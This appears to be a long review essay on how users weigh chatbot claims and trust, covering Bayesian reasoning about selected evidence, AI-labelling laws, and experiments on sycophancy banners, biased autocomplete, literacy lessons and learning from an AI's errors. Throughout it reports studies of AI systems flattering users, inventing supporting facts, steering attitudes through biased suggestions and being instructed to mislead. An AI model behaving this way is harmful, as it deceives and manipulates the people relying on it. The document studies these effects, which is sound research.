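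*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a starker example. A coin comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever happened, the odds are now 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they report every head and leave out every tail, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. The same true report supports opposite conclusions, depending on the speaker's rule for choosing what to mention.

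*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a related result from economics. In its model, buyers expect that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. Suppose every furnace has an efficiency rating from 1 to 10, which a seller can reveal or withhold but can't fake. If buyers assumed that a hidden rating was average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or more would reveal it. The ratings still hidden would then average 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by revealing theirs too. This continues until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by revealing it, so buyers can safely assume that a hidden rating is a 1.

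Under this reasoning, a single favourable house should leave Andy with a much weaker belief than in the calculation above, which assumed the chatbot would only ever show one. Suppose he knows that the chatbot has records for ten houses and would show him every favourable one. If it shows him one, the other nine must be unfavourable, and his belief should fall to about 0.002. Three favourable houses would still count against the claim, leaving his belief at 0.24, lower than where it began. Four would raise it to 0.81.

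Buyers can reason like this only if they know that the seller has the information and could easily prove it. Chatbot users generally know neither. The chatbot may not have looked for the other nine houses, so Andy can't infer much from its failure to mention them. He may therefore have to allow for both possibilities. If he thinks it equally likely that the neighbour came up by chance and that the chatbot picked her out of ten, his belief should be about 0.48. A notice that somebody has instructed the chatbot to persuade him should move him from 0.48 towards 0.40. The experiments on disclosed intent, covered later, test whether such notices have that effect on real people.

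People can take this reasoning too far. Yudkowsky warns against using it to dismiss whatever evidence one dislikes, since anyone can object to an unwelcome argument by saying that the speaker chose it. If Andy has followed the heat pump debate for years, he already knows the best evidence on both sides, so he learns nothing new from an advocate leaving some of it out. Selective evidence is most likely to mislead people who are hearing about a subject for the first time and from one side only. They can partly protect themselves by listening to an opposing advocate, for instance by asking the gas supplier's chatbot. If each chatbot showed everything that helped its case, the two together would reveal all ten houses.

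### How an answer changes trust in the speaker

So far Andy has used his trust in the chatbot to judge its answers. He can also use the answers to judge the chatbot. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, his trust after hearing a claim is

P(chatbot is reliable, given the claim) = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

When a is 0.5, trust rises if the listener thought the claim more likely than not, and falls if they thought it less likely. Suppose Andy's r starts at 0.2. If the chatbot tells him that insulating the loft will lower his bills, which he already thinks is 90% likely, his trust rises to 0.31. If it says that heat pumps are cheaper, which he thinks is 30% likely, his trust falls to 0.13. In the second case, he comes to believe the claim a little more and trust the chatbot a little less, and both changes are justified. So someone who adopts some of a speaker's view while trusting the speaker less isn't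 necessarily confused.

People do revise their trust in a speaker after hearing a claim, though more consistently upwards than downwards. In another experiment by Collins and colleagues, 131 participants rated a speaker's reliability before and after hearing the speaker make a claim. Expected claims raised the ratings by 0.45 points out of 10, and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people, expected claims again raised the ratings, by 0.51 points, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.20, which could have been chance. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their trust after an unlikely claim.

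The revised trust carries over to other subjects. Collins and colleagues had 416 people read a scenario in which they overheard a speaker say something to someone else, and the speaker later made a neutral claim to them on a new topic. Although nobody had asked them to think about the speaker's reliability, participants found the neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing when the first remark had been expected than when it had been unexpected.

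This can add up quickly. If a chatbot that Andy distrusts makes four separate claims that he already finds 90% likely, his trust should rise from 0.2 to 0.72 according to the formula, even though he hasn't checked anything. If it then tells him that heat pumps are cheaper, his belief should go to 0.73, compared with 0.39 if it had told him this at the start of the conversation.

By leaving a at 0.5, Andy assumes that an unreliable chatbot would have got these easy matters wrong half the time. That is doubtful, because a system that produces likely continuations of text will tend to repeat what most people think about loft insulation, whether or not it is reliable about heat pumps. If an unreliable chatbot would make the plausible claim 90% of the time, hearing it should leave Andy's trust unchanged at 0.2. For the same reason, users should not trust a sycophantic chatbot more when it agrees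 with them, since it validates them even when they are wrong.

Merdes and colleagues doubt that plausibility alone can establish reliability. They simulated listeners who received ten reports on one claim from a single source and revised both their belief and their trust after each report. Listeners who began with no information about the claim ended up hardly more accurate than one who kept a fixed, moderately trusting attitude. None of them could recognise a source that usually lied, because they started out trusting it slightly and so mistook consistent lies for truths. Good background knowledge of how often such claims are true made their trust more accurate in many cases but improved their beliefs less.

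Listeners also lose track of the connection between their trust in the speaker and their belief in the claim, because in practice everyone updates step by step. They trust the speaker more because they believe the claim, and then believe the claim more because they trust the speaker. Merdes and colleagues note that to avoid counting the same evidence twice, listeners would have to remember every report and recalculate from their original trust each time. The better remedy is to compare some of the speaker's past claims with known outcomes, as the children in the last section did with the names of familiar objects.

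People can also polarise because they start with different views of how reliable their sources are, as Henderson and Gebharter (2021) show with a Bayesian model in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*. Suppose two people each give a claim a probability of 0.5, then hear one chatbot affirm it and another deny it. Each gives one chatbot an r of 0.8 and the other 0.2, but they disagree about which is which. The person who trusts the affirming chatbot more ends at 0.86, and the other person ends at 0.14. Neither has made an error in reasoning, though at least one has misjudged a chatbot.

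### When following a distrusted speaker is a mistake

Andy starts at odds of 3 to 7, so he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 7/3, or about 2.3, to end up thinking the claim more likely true than false. The neighbour's bills, which he verified, are strong enough if she came up by chance, and he can then accept the chatbot's conclusion however little he trusts the chatbot. The chatbot's word alone is strong enough only if r is above 0.4. A favourable house that the chatbot picked out is strong enough only if the chatbot had five or fewer to choose from. With r at 0.2, a story that he can't check is much too weak.

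Adopting a distrusted speaker's conclusion is generally irrational when the speaker would have been nearly as likely to say the same thing, with the same evidence, if the conclusion were false. How small a difference in likelihood is too small depends on what the listener already believed, so the answer can differ between two people in the same conversation. The participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues are a doubtful case, because the city was fictional and they could not independently verify any of the assistant's facts. Arguments from facts already in the expert assessment could reasonably have influenced them, but anything the assistant added should have counted for little with those who distrusted it.

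By this standard, how much a warning should change someone's belief depends on what evidence they have. If a warning lowers Andy's trust from 0.8 to 0.2, his belief should drop from 0.79 to 0.39 when he has only the chatbot's word, but should stay at 0.72 when he has checked a reason that nobody selected. An experiment in which a warning leaves beliefs unchanged is therefore evidence of a failure only if participants had nothing but the chatbot's word.

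Ibrahim and colleagues tested a banner that warned people specifically about sycophancy, so its failure is harder to excuse than most. Approval that a chatbot gives to everyone has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave users exactly as sure of themselves as before. If the chatbot's approval had made people surer of themselves, those who saw the banner and believed it should have ended up less sure than those who didn't see it. But if people were persuaded by reasons the chatbot drew from their own quarrel, they could check the facts from memory, so the banner had less to correct. Some correction was still needed, because a chatbot that always takes the user's side will leave out the reasons against that side.

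## Labels that identify the speaker as an AI

The sycophancy banner warned of a particular fault, but most chatbot notices only identify the speaker as an AI. Such a label can help only people who already have an opinion about how far to trust AI and who apply that opinion once they know they are talking to one.

Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic now require labels that identify the speaker as an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) justify them on the grounds that people who know they are interacting with an AI can make informed decisions about its output, avoid relying on it too much and "calibrate their trust" in what it tells them. For this to work, people have to notice the label, believe it, adjust their trust in the speaker and weigh the content accordingly. They also need a roughly accurate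 idea of how reliable AI is, which the label does not provide.

### What the laws require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people learn, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. There is an exception if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. According to the European Commission's guidelines, one prominent notice will usually be enough, though companies will probably need to repeat it in riskier settings, such as health advice, financial advice and AI companions. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant". The Commission also mentions "banner blindness", where people see a notice so often that they stop noticing it.

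Article 50 also covers text that people read outside a conversation. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Providers must add machine-readable marks to everything their systems generate. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

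Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that the US Congress considered two labelling bills in 2023 but passed neither. States have since written their own rules. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Operators generally have to tell users that they are talking to an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. But they must always tell users they know to be minors, and must repeat the notice at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.

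California's governor signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It replaces the earlier provisions for minors but not the general rule. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its new duties begin that July. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to reach some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions, because it keeps SB 243's broad definition.

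Eleven other states have passed laws on companion chatbots. All twelve laws require providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York has also passed a law that will bar chatbots from pretending to children that they are human from 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

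The exceptions for obvious cases make sense if the aim is to prevent impersonation. But they also show that a label can do little about overreliance, since somebody who opens a chatbot to ask about heat pumps already knows it is an AI. The policy organisation Interface makes a similar objection in its *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), arguing that people can be misled by an AI even when they know it is one. It also objects that harmless content gets the same label as a deceptive deepfake.

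### The same message with different authors

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS Nexus in 2026) is the most direct test of an identity label. The researchers asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rate it again. Each participant saw one of four policies: geoengineering, drug importation, salaries for college athletes, or the liability of social media platforms. The researchers chose issues on which few people hold firm views, so that the messages, and therefore the labels, would have the best chance of having an effect.

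OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all four messages, which used evidence and expert endorsements, and the researchers edited them only to correct factual errors. Participants who read about the same policy saw the same text. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who saw a label identifying the author, 92.0% believed it. The preprint's figure of 94.6% was for the AI label alone. The table shows how much the AI label changed support for the policy, after adjusting for each person's starting view.

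| Comparison | Everyone | Only those who believed their label |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96) | −0.09 points (−1.96 to 1.78) |
| AI label against human-expert label | −1.04 points (−2.89 to 0.80) | −1.82 points (−3.74 to 0.10) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and all four include zero. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have reduced a message's effect by at most 1.73 points, a little over a sixth of the average effect. The labels also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was, how confident they were in their views, or whether they would share it.

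The last figure in the table is borderline (p = 0.063) and may reflect a real, small preference for the human expert. But before calculating it, Gallegos and colleagues removed 74 people who doubted the human label and only 29 who doubted the AI label. If the doubters were also less persuaded by the message, removing them would make the human expert look more persuasive than he was. Most labelling laws would add an AI label to unlabelled text, and even a real preference for human experts wouldn't mean that doing so has any effect.

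Age was the only personal characteristic that seemed to matter. Older participants moved 3.13 points less when they thought an AI had written the message than when they thought a human had. Political party, education, knowledge of the policy and experience with AI made no detectable difference.

The label in this experiment, "Expert AI model", was partly a recommendation, which the law does not require. A plain "AI-generated" label might have had a different effect. The data are also from July 2024. People have used AI a great deal since then, and their opinion of it may have risen or fallen, which could change the label's effect.

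This experiment also may not show an AI persuading people who distrust it, because participants rated the message on the policy as about equally accurate whoever they thought had written it. But it does show that knowing who wrote a message need not make readers more sceptical, even when the label tells them something new, as it would have for many here. Of the participants without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

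A second experiment used conversations instead of a single message, and targeted beliefs that people already held. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and Alonso, 2025), 955 people talked to a language model that argued against a conspiracy theory or other unwarranted belief of theirs. The researchers told some participants that the model was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert, and also varied whether it wrote in a human-like tone. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, and neither the description nor the tone made a significant difference to this effect.

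Boissin and colleagues conclude that the model persuaded people through its messages and not because it was an AI. The result fits that conclusion, although a sample of this size could easily miss a small difference between the two descriptions. Every participant also received a description of the author, so the experiment compares two descriptions and doesn't measure the effect of adding a label.

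The model presented facts and evidence against poorly founded beliefs. If the words "AI tool" had made participants dismiss it, more of them would have kept those beliefs, which would have been a bad result.

Neither experiment compared an identity label with a more informative notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made that comparison using a notice about persuasive intent, and Ibrahim and colleagues used one about sycophancy. Later sections cover their results.

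### Labels that lower ratings

In other experiments, labels do make people more sceptical of the content, at least in what they say about it. Altay and Gilardi (2023) found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. They attribute this to readers assuming that an AI had done all the work. Some other evidence supports that explanation, since readers also seem to find a message less credible when it is labelled as AI-generated than when it is labelled as merely AI-influenced. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, likewise found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that.

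Labels do harm when they lower ratings for true headlines, and they may even make readers worse at telling true claims from false ones. The Debrief described an experiment on health and science messages in which disclosing the use of AI made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a change in trust in a speaker shifts belief in everything the speaker asserts in the same direction, so no single change in trust could produce this pattern. Readers must have taken the label to mean different things for different messages. This may not happen generally, but where it does, a rule that puts labels on all AI text would do harm.

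These results may differ from those of Gallegos and colleagues because the texts were different. A headline usually makes a claim without giving reasons, so a reader who can't check it has little to go on besides its source. The policy messages included reasons. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that people find logical, factual text credible whoever wrote it, and expect labels to matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. Readers had to take much of the evidence in the messages on trust, so someone who really thought the AI less reliable than the human expert should have discounted that evidence.

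The questions differ too. People asked how credible a labelled message is can easily base their answer on the label and report their general opinion of AI, but people asked whether colleges should pay their athletes are more likely to think about the athletes. Earlier research cited by Gallegos and colleagues found that people's ratings of political messages do not necessarily match how much those messages persuade them.

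Even when a label lowers trust, the resulting change in attitudes may also be too small to detect. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 10 points, a fifth of that effect depends on trust in the author, and a label lowers that trust by a fifth. The label then reduces the message's effect by only 0.4 points. Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect a 3-point difference between the AI and human labels, so they would almost certainly have missed an effect this small. In such a case, trust ratings could fall noticeably while attitudes seemed unchanged, even though every participant was adjusting their beliefs to their trust.

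### When a label tells people something new

Unlike chatbot users, people scrolling through social media often don't know who wrote what they are reading. Suppose Andy sees an anonymous post claiming, without reasons, that heat pumps are cheaper to run. He would give a human author a 0.6 chance of being reliable and an AI a 0.4 chance. He thinks each is equally likely to have written the post, so his trust in the author is 0.5. If an unreliable author would make the claim half the time, Andy's belief in the claim should rise from 0.3 to 0.56.

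An AI label on the post lowers his trust to 0.4, so his belief should rise only to 0.50. If he had asked a chatbot the same question, his trust would have been 0.4 from the start, so a label on the chatbot would have changed nothing. So a label can reasonably change belief when the reader is unsure whether a human or an AI wrote the text, but the change is small if the reader thinks humans and AIs are about equally reliable.

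The change in belief that a label justifies can be much larger when the content is evidence only if a particular person wrote it. Say Andy reads two posts by homeowners whose bills fell after they installed heat pumps. If he takes them to be honest and typical, each has a likelihood ratio of 6, the same as his neighbour's experience, and together they should raise his belief from 0.3 to 0.94. If he then learns that an AI made up both posts, including the houses and the bills, his belief should go back to 0.3.

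The same applies when readers treat the number of voices as evidence. Gallegos and colleagues describe how a small group could flood social media with AI-generated posts to make a policy or candidate look more popular than it is. A reader who sees a hundred supportive comments might reasonably conclude that many people agree, and labels showing that an AI wrote them all would remove the basis for that conclusion. Experiments with a single expert-style message don't test this use of labels, so their null results are no reason to abandon it.

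Getting the labels onto the posts is difficult. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, even when they share the results on social media. A company that invents satisfied homeowners is not exempt, but labelling them as AI would defeat its purpose.

Incomplete labelling could also make readers trust unlabelled posts too much. If Andy believes that the labelling law works, he will assume that a human wrote any post without a label. His trust in the anonymous post then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and his belief from 0.56 to 0.63. If an AI wrote the post, his belief should be only 0.50, so the law has moved him further from the right answer.

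## Warnings about an AI's faults, and experience of its errors

A fault warning tells readers that an AI may make mistakes, be biased or flatter them, whereas an identity label leaves them to rely on what they already think of AI. In several experiments, fault warnings did not detectably change how much the AI influenced people, even though the warnings lowered people's opinion of it or at least told them plainly what was wrong with it. If people over-believed AI only because they didn't know its weaknesses, these warnings should have helped where identity labels fail.

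### Three banners above a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues compared three banners with no banner. One stated only that the chatbot was an AI and not human. Another gave the sycophancy warning, and the third added that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being. Each participant had been in a dispute over something like excluding someone or interfering in somebody else's business. They discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that took their side. Then they rated the chatbot and said how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

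The identity banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table shows the effects of the two fault warnings compared with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective its answers seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
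| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Even the effects on trust are small. A fall of 0.18 standard deviations means the average person who saw the warning banner trusted the chatbot's morals less than about 57% of people who saw no banner did. If the warning had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

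Before collecting the data, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. They would conclude that a warning had failed to reduce the chatbot's influence only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of that size. Of the four results, only the longer warning's effect on making amends meets this rule. The plain sycophancy warning's effect on making amends does not, and neither warning meets it for people's belief that they were in the right, where the intervals include falls of 0.19 and 0.20. These three results are inconclusive, so the paper's title, which says that labels do not shift the AI's influence, is too strong for them.

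The two warnings also lowered people's belief that they were in the right by almost the same amount. If the groups were the same size, pooling them would give a fall of about 0.085 (p ≈ 0.08), just short of the usual threshold for significance. The researchers measured this belief with a single question, and random error in the answers makes a standardised effect look smaller than it is.

The result on making amends is the better evidence for a gap between trust and influence. The longer warning lowered moral trust by 0.16 but did not measurably change willingness to make amends, and the upper limit of the interval was an improvement of 0.09. But if only half of that willingness depended on trust in the chatbot, we would expect an improvement of just 0.08, which is within the interval.

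Everyone in the experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show what share of the flattery's effect the warnings removed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had already found that such a chatbot makes people less willing to repair a conflict. If flattery raises people's belief that they are in the right by 0.4 standard deviations, for example, the warning experiment can't rule out that a warning removes 0.08 (a fifth of the effect) or 0.2 (half of it).

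The warnings may also protect people by discouraging them from returning to the chatbot. Those who saw the warnings said they were less likely to use it again, though they might not have stayed away in practice.

Another experiment, reported in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026), tested warning labels in political discussions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic AI produced.

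### What a perfectly rational user could do with a warning

Perhaps no warning could work, because users have no way to tell honest agreement from flattery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* by simulating a user who doesn't know whether vaccines are safe (in the simulation they are) and starts at even odds. In each of 100 rounds, she tells the chatbot which way she leans. The chatbot looks at two pieces of news, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and when answering impartially, it reports one at random. When answering sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports what she just said, and makes it up if necessary. She then revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

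When the user assumed the chatbot was impartial but it was always sycophantic, she became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous in half of the conversations. The researchers then gave her the equivalent of a warning, so that she knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often from its answers. This made false certainty much rarer at every level of sycophancy, but it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the answers were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery became easy to detect and the risk fell again. A chatbot that flattered her using only true facts was harder to detect than one that invented facts, and it misled her more even after the warning.

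The remaining risk is small, however. Probability theory implies that a user who starts at even odds and understands the chatbot's strategy correctly will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the degrees of sycophancy she considers possible. So a warning can in principle be very useful to someone who applies it properly. The chatbot in the banner experiment always took the user's side, the kind of flattery the simulated user found easiest to detect. But real participants had only eight turns to notice it, and the banner didn't tell them how often to expect it.

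Real users can notice flattery and still keep using a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Transcripts show that both came to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy and still got worse. These cases are weak evidence of how often suspicion helps, since a user who became suspicious and stopped would not have made the news. In the interviews and surveys that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who detected sycophancy took the chatbot less seriously, while others found its behaviour acceptable or even desirable, including one who described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

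### Warnings about biased writing suggestions

An AI can also influence people who are not asking it for anything. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about a social or political issue. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the issues included standardised tests in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. As participants wrote, an AI assistant offered suggestions for how to continue, which the researchers had biased towards one side.

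A survey afterwards found that participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. Most had not noticed that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had shifted. Warning them about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped".

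This result may not carry over fully to chatbots, because an autocomplete tool doesn't hold a conversation, but it does show a general difficulty with warnings. Someone warned that the suggestions will be biased still has to recognise the bias in a particular half-sentence about the death penalty, and most participants evidently didn't. If the warning comes afterwards, the writer has to work out which of their current opinions came from the AI.

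### Why people may accept a warning and not apply it

The writing experiments suggest that people persuade themselves with text they helped to produce. The suggestions influenced participants more when they came from the writing assistant than when participants read them as static text, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute the difference partly to people building the AI's view into their own writing. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, adds that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain their influence. Once a claim is in our own words, a warning about the AI may no longer seem to apply to it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Scientific American reports that attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text. Their shift is notable because they chose to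 ignore the suggestions and were probably among the more resistant participants.

A flattering chatbot may influence people by making them feel understood. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as one of several possible explanations for why their banners failed, since the banners did not detectably change how understood, validated and cared for participants felt. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), from an overlapping group of researchers, found that most people preferred a sycophantic AI to the alternatives because it made them feel most understood. This explains why people like such a chatbot, but not necessarily why they believe it. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme in political conversations, while validation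 made the conversations more enjoyable. Feeling understood could still matter more in a quarrel with a friend than in a discussion of gun control, but nobody has shown that it made the banners fail.

People may also think that a warning is meant for others, which psychologists call the third-person effect. A participant would then agree that the chatbot flatters people but conclude that it was right in their own case. The ratings count against the simplest version of this idea, because participants who saw a fault warning rated the chatbot as less objective in their own conversation. They therefore applied the warning to the answers they had received, at least a little. They may still have exempted their own conduct from doubt, since somebody can think both "it would have said that to anyone" and "I was right anyway". Thinking both is reasonable as long as the chatbot's approval hasn't made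 them any surer that they were right.

An earlier study of flattery between humans, *Insincere flattery actually works* (Chan and Sengupta, 2010), found that marketers' compliments still affected people who recognised them as insincere. People corrected their considered opinion of the flatterer, but their first, favourable reaction persisted and had more influence on what they did. This resembles the banner results, although Chan and Sengupta studied attitudes to the flatterer, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked people about themselves. The banner experiment also collected only considered answers to survey questions, so it can't show whether a more favourable reaction persisted alongside them.

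Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a label may give users a false sense of understanding the system and so make them rely on it more. They cite two studies in support. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI relied on it more. The other study, which looked at what happens when students receive a proper lesson about an AI's faults, doesn't support the idea well.

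### Lessons about what an AI gets wrong

A short lesson can explain far more than a banner. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested such a lesson with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent an average of just over four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. All the students then saw eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

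| | Students with the full lesson | Students with the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct solutions | 63% | 81% |
| Accepted wrong solutions | 49% | 56% |

The lesson made students reject significantly more correct solutions, but the fall in accepted mistakes was not statistically significant. If we take the percentages at face value, the lesson made students worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, since the gap between their acceptance rates shrank from 25 percentage points to 14. Students showed no sign of relying on ChatGPT more because they thought they understood it.

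Puppart and Aru considered whether the lesson had simply made students warier of ChatGPT, but thought this unlikely because the students should then have accepted fewer wrong solutions too. The sample is too small to rule this out. The reported figures give a 95% confidence interval for the change in acceptance of wrong solutions from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13, so the lesson may well have reduced acceptance of good and bad advice equally.

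Time spent deciding showed a similar pattern. Students who took longer over the solutions accepted fewer of them, whether the solutions were wrong or correct. Students who rejected a wrong solution from ChatGPT still had to solve the puzzle themselves. They chose from a list of four answers and were right in only 22 of 69 cases.

Other lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), who found that a five-minute text reduced both acceptance of wrong AI advice and rejection of correct advice. They also cite Chiang and Yin (2021), who reduced overreliance on an AI with a short text warning that it performed worse on unfamiliar data. Unlike a general notice about mistakes, that warning explained when to be suspicious. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop reduced 116 students' uncritical use of a language model for a science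 task. Most plausibly, lessons help when they teach people to recognise the conditions under which an AI fails, and four minutes of general caution are too little. But these experiments used different tasks and systems as well as different lessons, so the comparison is loose.

### Learning from an AI's record

People may learn more from an AI's actual mistakes than from a description of them. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone who talked to an adviser had read that it might not always be correct and that they should think critically about what it told them. In the first two experiments, 251 students talked to the AI about four questions they felt sure of, then one they felt very unsure of. On the last question, the AI always argued against the student's answer. The table shows how often students adopted the AI's answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have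 switched by chance.

| How often the AI had been right before | Students told the correct answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 95% | 90% |
| Half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the warning in the instructions didn't stop students from following an AI that had been wrong four times in a row. With feedback they became warier, though 61% still followed it. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, which makes this one of the clearest cases of people following an AI they distrust. However, students gave these ratings after learning the answer to the last question, so some may have trusted the AI more when they followed it.

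The AI's record alone can't justify most students' decision to follow it after four mistakes. Suppose a student expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds that expectation as firmly as if she had seen it get eight answers right and two wrong. After four more errors, she should put its accuracy at 8 in 14, or 57%. If she is 60% confident in her own answer, the AI's answer has a 47% chance of being right, so she has slightly more reason to keep her own. With a weaker initial expectation, she would have a stronger reason to keep it. But the students had also heard arguments, and on the last question the AI was arguing for the correct answer about half the time.

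The figures from Jones and colleagues given earlier come from a later experiment with 420 students. This time the final question was one the student had answered correctly with 95% confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 21% of students still followed an AI that had always been wrong when they conversed with it, but only 6% did so when it just displayed its answer.

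The same experiment also showed a drawback of learning from experience. Feedback that confirmed an AI's good record raised the share of students who followed its first wrong answer from 38% to 67%, even though they had to give up a correct answer to do so. Their trust was well founded, but it made them more vulnerable to that error. Most people's experience of chatbots is probably closer to this than to four errors in a row. They can use a chatbot's track record to judge how far to trust it in general, but not to work out which of its answers to doubt.

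Users also see fewer errors than a chatbot makes. Suppose 5% of its claims are false and Andy can check one claim in five. Then only one claim in a hundred is an error he can catch, and he has a 37% chance of getting through a hundred claims without encountering one. If he asks about a quarrel with a friend, he may never find out who was right, so the flattering chatbot in the banner experiment could flatter him for years without him noticing a pattern of errors.

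The experiments may make people look worse at learning without feedback than they usually are. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had answered two correctly and two incorrectly. Both the reliable and the unreliable AI agreed with the student on two of the four, so a student who judged the AI by how often it agreed with her could not have told from these questions which one she had. The small children who noticed that a brush isn't a plate had an easier task, and so do adults who use a chatbot in their own field.

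Still, the students had some evidence that they did not use. In the experiment with 420 students, those without feedback went along with the AI in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, so they resisted many of its false claims. But they followed the AI that had made those claims just as readily on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

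Past errors also seem to reduce an AI's influence more than a human's. In the last experiment, all decision-makers received feedback. An AI adviser persuaded 90% of them on the final question if it had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. The difference may be because people expect software to behave consistently, or because the human advisers often explained even correct answers badly. The AI also had more trust to lose, since it won 83% of first disagreements, compared with 50% for humans.

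People learned from feedback that an AI was wrong, but not why. In the first experiment, students thought it almost equally likely that the AI that was always wrong had made honest mistakes (an average rating of 5.7 out of 7) and that somebody had told it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). In fact, the researchers had instructed it to mislead the students, and it could have answered correctly if asked to.

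## Warnings that an AI is trying to persuade

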